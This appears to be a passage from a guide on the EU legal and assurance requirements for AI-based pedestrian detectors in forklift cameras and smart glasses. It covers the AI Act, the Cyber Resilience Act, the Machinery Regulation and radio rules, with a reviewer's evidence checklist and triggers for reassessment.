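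A safety component in a regulated product is high-risk under this second route only if the product needs a third-party assessment. The amended definition counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the maker of the glasses can't avoid that classification by calling the detector "user assistance". But an assessment required solely because of radio interference, for example, doesn't make a product high-risk. Ordinary consumer glasses will therefore probably stay outside Article 15, while medical ones that need a third-party assessment will fall under it.

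Under the grace period described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage improvements, because a manufacturer that replaces a weak detector with a hardened one in 2029 might lose the grace period if authorities consider the change significant.

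Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), find shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions and want to help develop the measurement methods that Article 15 calls for. They also distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. A printed patch is an attack, so it falls under cybersecurity, while a naturally scratched lens falls under robustness. A manufacturer can meet the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act, but must still show separately that the detector copes with scratches, fog and low sun.

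### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It exempts medical devices and type-approved vehicles, which have their own rules. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

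The manufacturer must report a break-in that puts malicious code into the update channel, because it is a severe incident. A researcher who fools the camera in good faith and reports it does not trigger this reporting duty. It is less clear whether the manufacturer must report an incident in which a worker wears a printed pattern to hide from the detector so that the trucks don't slow down. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a detector's blind spot could fit that definition.

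Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the rule that products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Every undefended transformer detector has a known weakness to small pixel changes, but a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Pixel changes inserted on the cable probably don't meet that condition if the camera authenticates its video, but a printed pattern that hides people in a filmed test at the real crossing probably does. The results of the physical tests may therefore determine whether the maker can sell the camera without a second sensor.

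For high-risk AI, the manufacturer's risk assessment should include adversarial attacks and data poisoning. If a security requirement can't apply to a product, the manufacturer has to justify this and address the risk another way, for example by restricting the product to trusted environments or informing users. The manufacturer must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, and longer if the product will be used longer, as is common in industry.

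The Act also favours separating security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible. It often isn't feasible for a detector, because retraining the model to resist adversarial patches also changes which ordinary pedestrians it detects. Every such security update therefore needs the full set of safety tests.

### Machinery and radio equipment

In December 2026, the forklift camera still falls under the European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006, which has no detailed rules on cyberattacks. The new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces it on 20 January 2027. Control systems will then have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption. A worker covering the lens to keep the trucks moving is easy to foresee, so the manufacturer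 should include that case.

The Regulation requires a third-party assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. It is debatable whether this requirement covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after training. The answer also affects whether the camera counts as high-risk AI, so the manufacturer should ask an assessment body early and keep the reply.

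The radio-equipment security rules have applied since 1 August 2025. Equipment that can reach the internet, directly or through a device such as a phone, must not harm networks. Internet-connected equipment and wearables that handle personal data must also protect that data and their users' privacy. Glasses that connect to a phone are covered unless they are medical devices, but a camera that uses only a cable is not radio equipment. The rules deal with matters such as access control, secure updates and stored data, so glasses could comply even if people can evade their detector by holding up a printed pattern.

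### Would a legal threshold help?

None of the laws or standards discussed here sets a numerical robustness threshold, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it. Careless companies can therefore pick an easy test, and a buyer can hardly compare one product's claim to be "robust against patches" with another's.

A single legal number would also be easy to misuse. A rule that detectors must keep half their mAP under pixel changes of up to 8/255 would push manufacturers towards adversarial training, which lowers everyday accuracy, even where an authenticated camera link already prevents the attack. It would be more useful to regulate the product's function, for example by limiting how often it may fail to slow down when faced with an adaptive printed attack of a stated size. Standards bodies could fix the test method and let the permitted failure rate depend on how serious the possible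 injury is.

### Evidence a reviewer can check

The reviewer should receive the following items and try out a few of the claims in person.

| Evidence | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| Intended use and assumed attacker | Does each excluded attack have a control that prevents it, or a named person who accepted the risk? |
| Hazards and requirements | Does every serious hazard lead to a requirement with a number? |
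| Identity of the release | Do the engine, thresholds, compiler version and chip match those of a device taken from stock? |
| Data record | Can the team trace images, labels and public weights to their sources, and did it keep the verification data out of training? |
| Engine acceptance tests | Did they run on the actual device, with limits set beforehand? |
| Ordinary trials | How many different people, places and days do they cover, and does the report include every failure? |
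| Attack trials | Did the testers adapt the attacks to the final defences and include a control pattern? Can the reviewer reproduce one result? |
| Timing tests | Does the report give the slowest frames on a hot device with all its other software running? |
| Device security | Does the device refuse an altered model and an outdated update? |
| Monitor and fallback | Does the truck slow down when the reviewer covers the lens or unplugs the camera? |
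| Legal file | Does it explain the product's classification, support period and reporting procedure? |
| Open doubts | Who accepted each one, and when will the team look at it again? |

It is also worth tracing one number from the summary back to the recordings. If the team can't produce recordings of the approaches behind "300 without a failure", the reviewer should disregard the figure.

### When to reassess

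An assurance case applies to one version of a product in one setting. The team should reopen it when any of the following happens:

- The detector, confidence threshold, tracker, calibration images, compiler or chip changes. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a change as a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the intended purpose.

- The site or the machine changes. Raising the truck's speed from 3 to 4 metres per second lengthens its stopping distance from 4.5 to 7.3 metres, so the old warning point is too late even though the detector works exactly as before.

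- Customers start using the product in a new way, for example by wearing the glasses on a bicycle.

- Someone publishes an attack that works within the assumed attacker's limits, or the model or a signing key leaks.

- A chip vendor announces a flaw in the accelerator or its driver.

- A person is hurt or nearly hurt, or the monitor's alarms and manual overrides become more frequent.

- The law or a relevant standard changes, or the support period is about to end.

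Some of these events require action before the reassessment is complete. If a leaked signing key could let an attacker install software that sends a false "clear" signal, the warehouse should run its trucks slowly until the manufacturer has replaced the key and checked the cameras.
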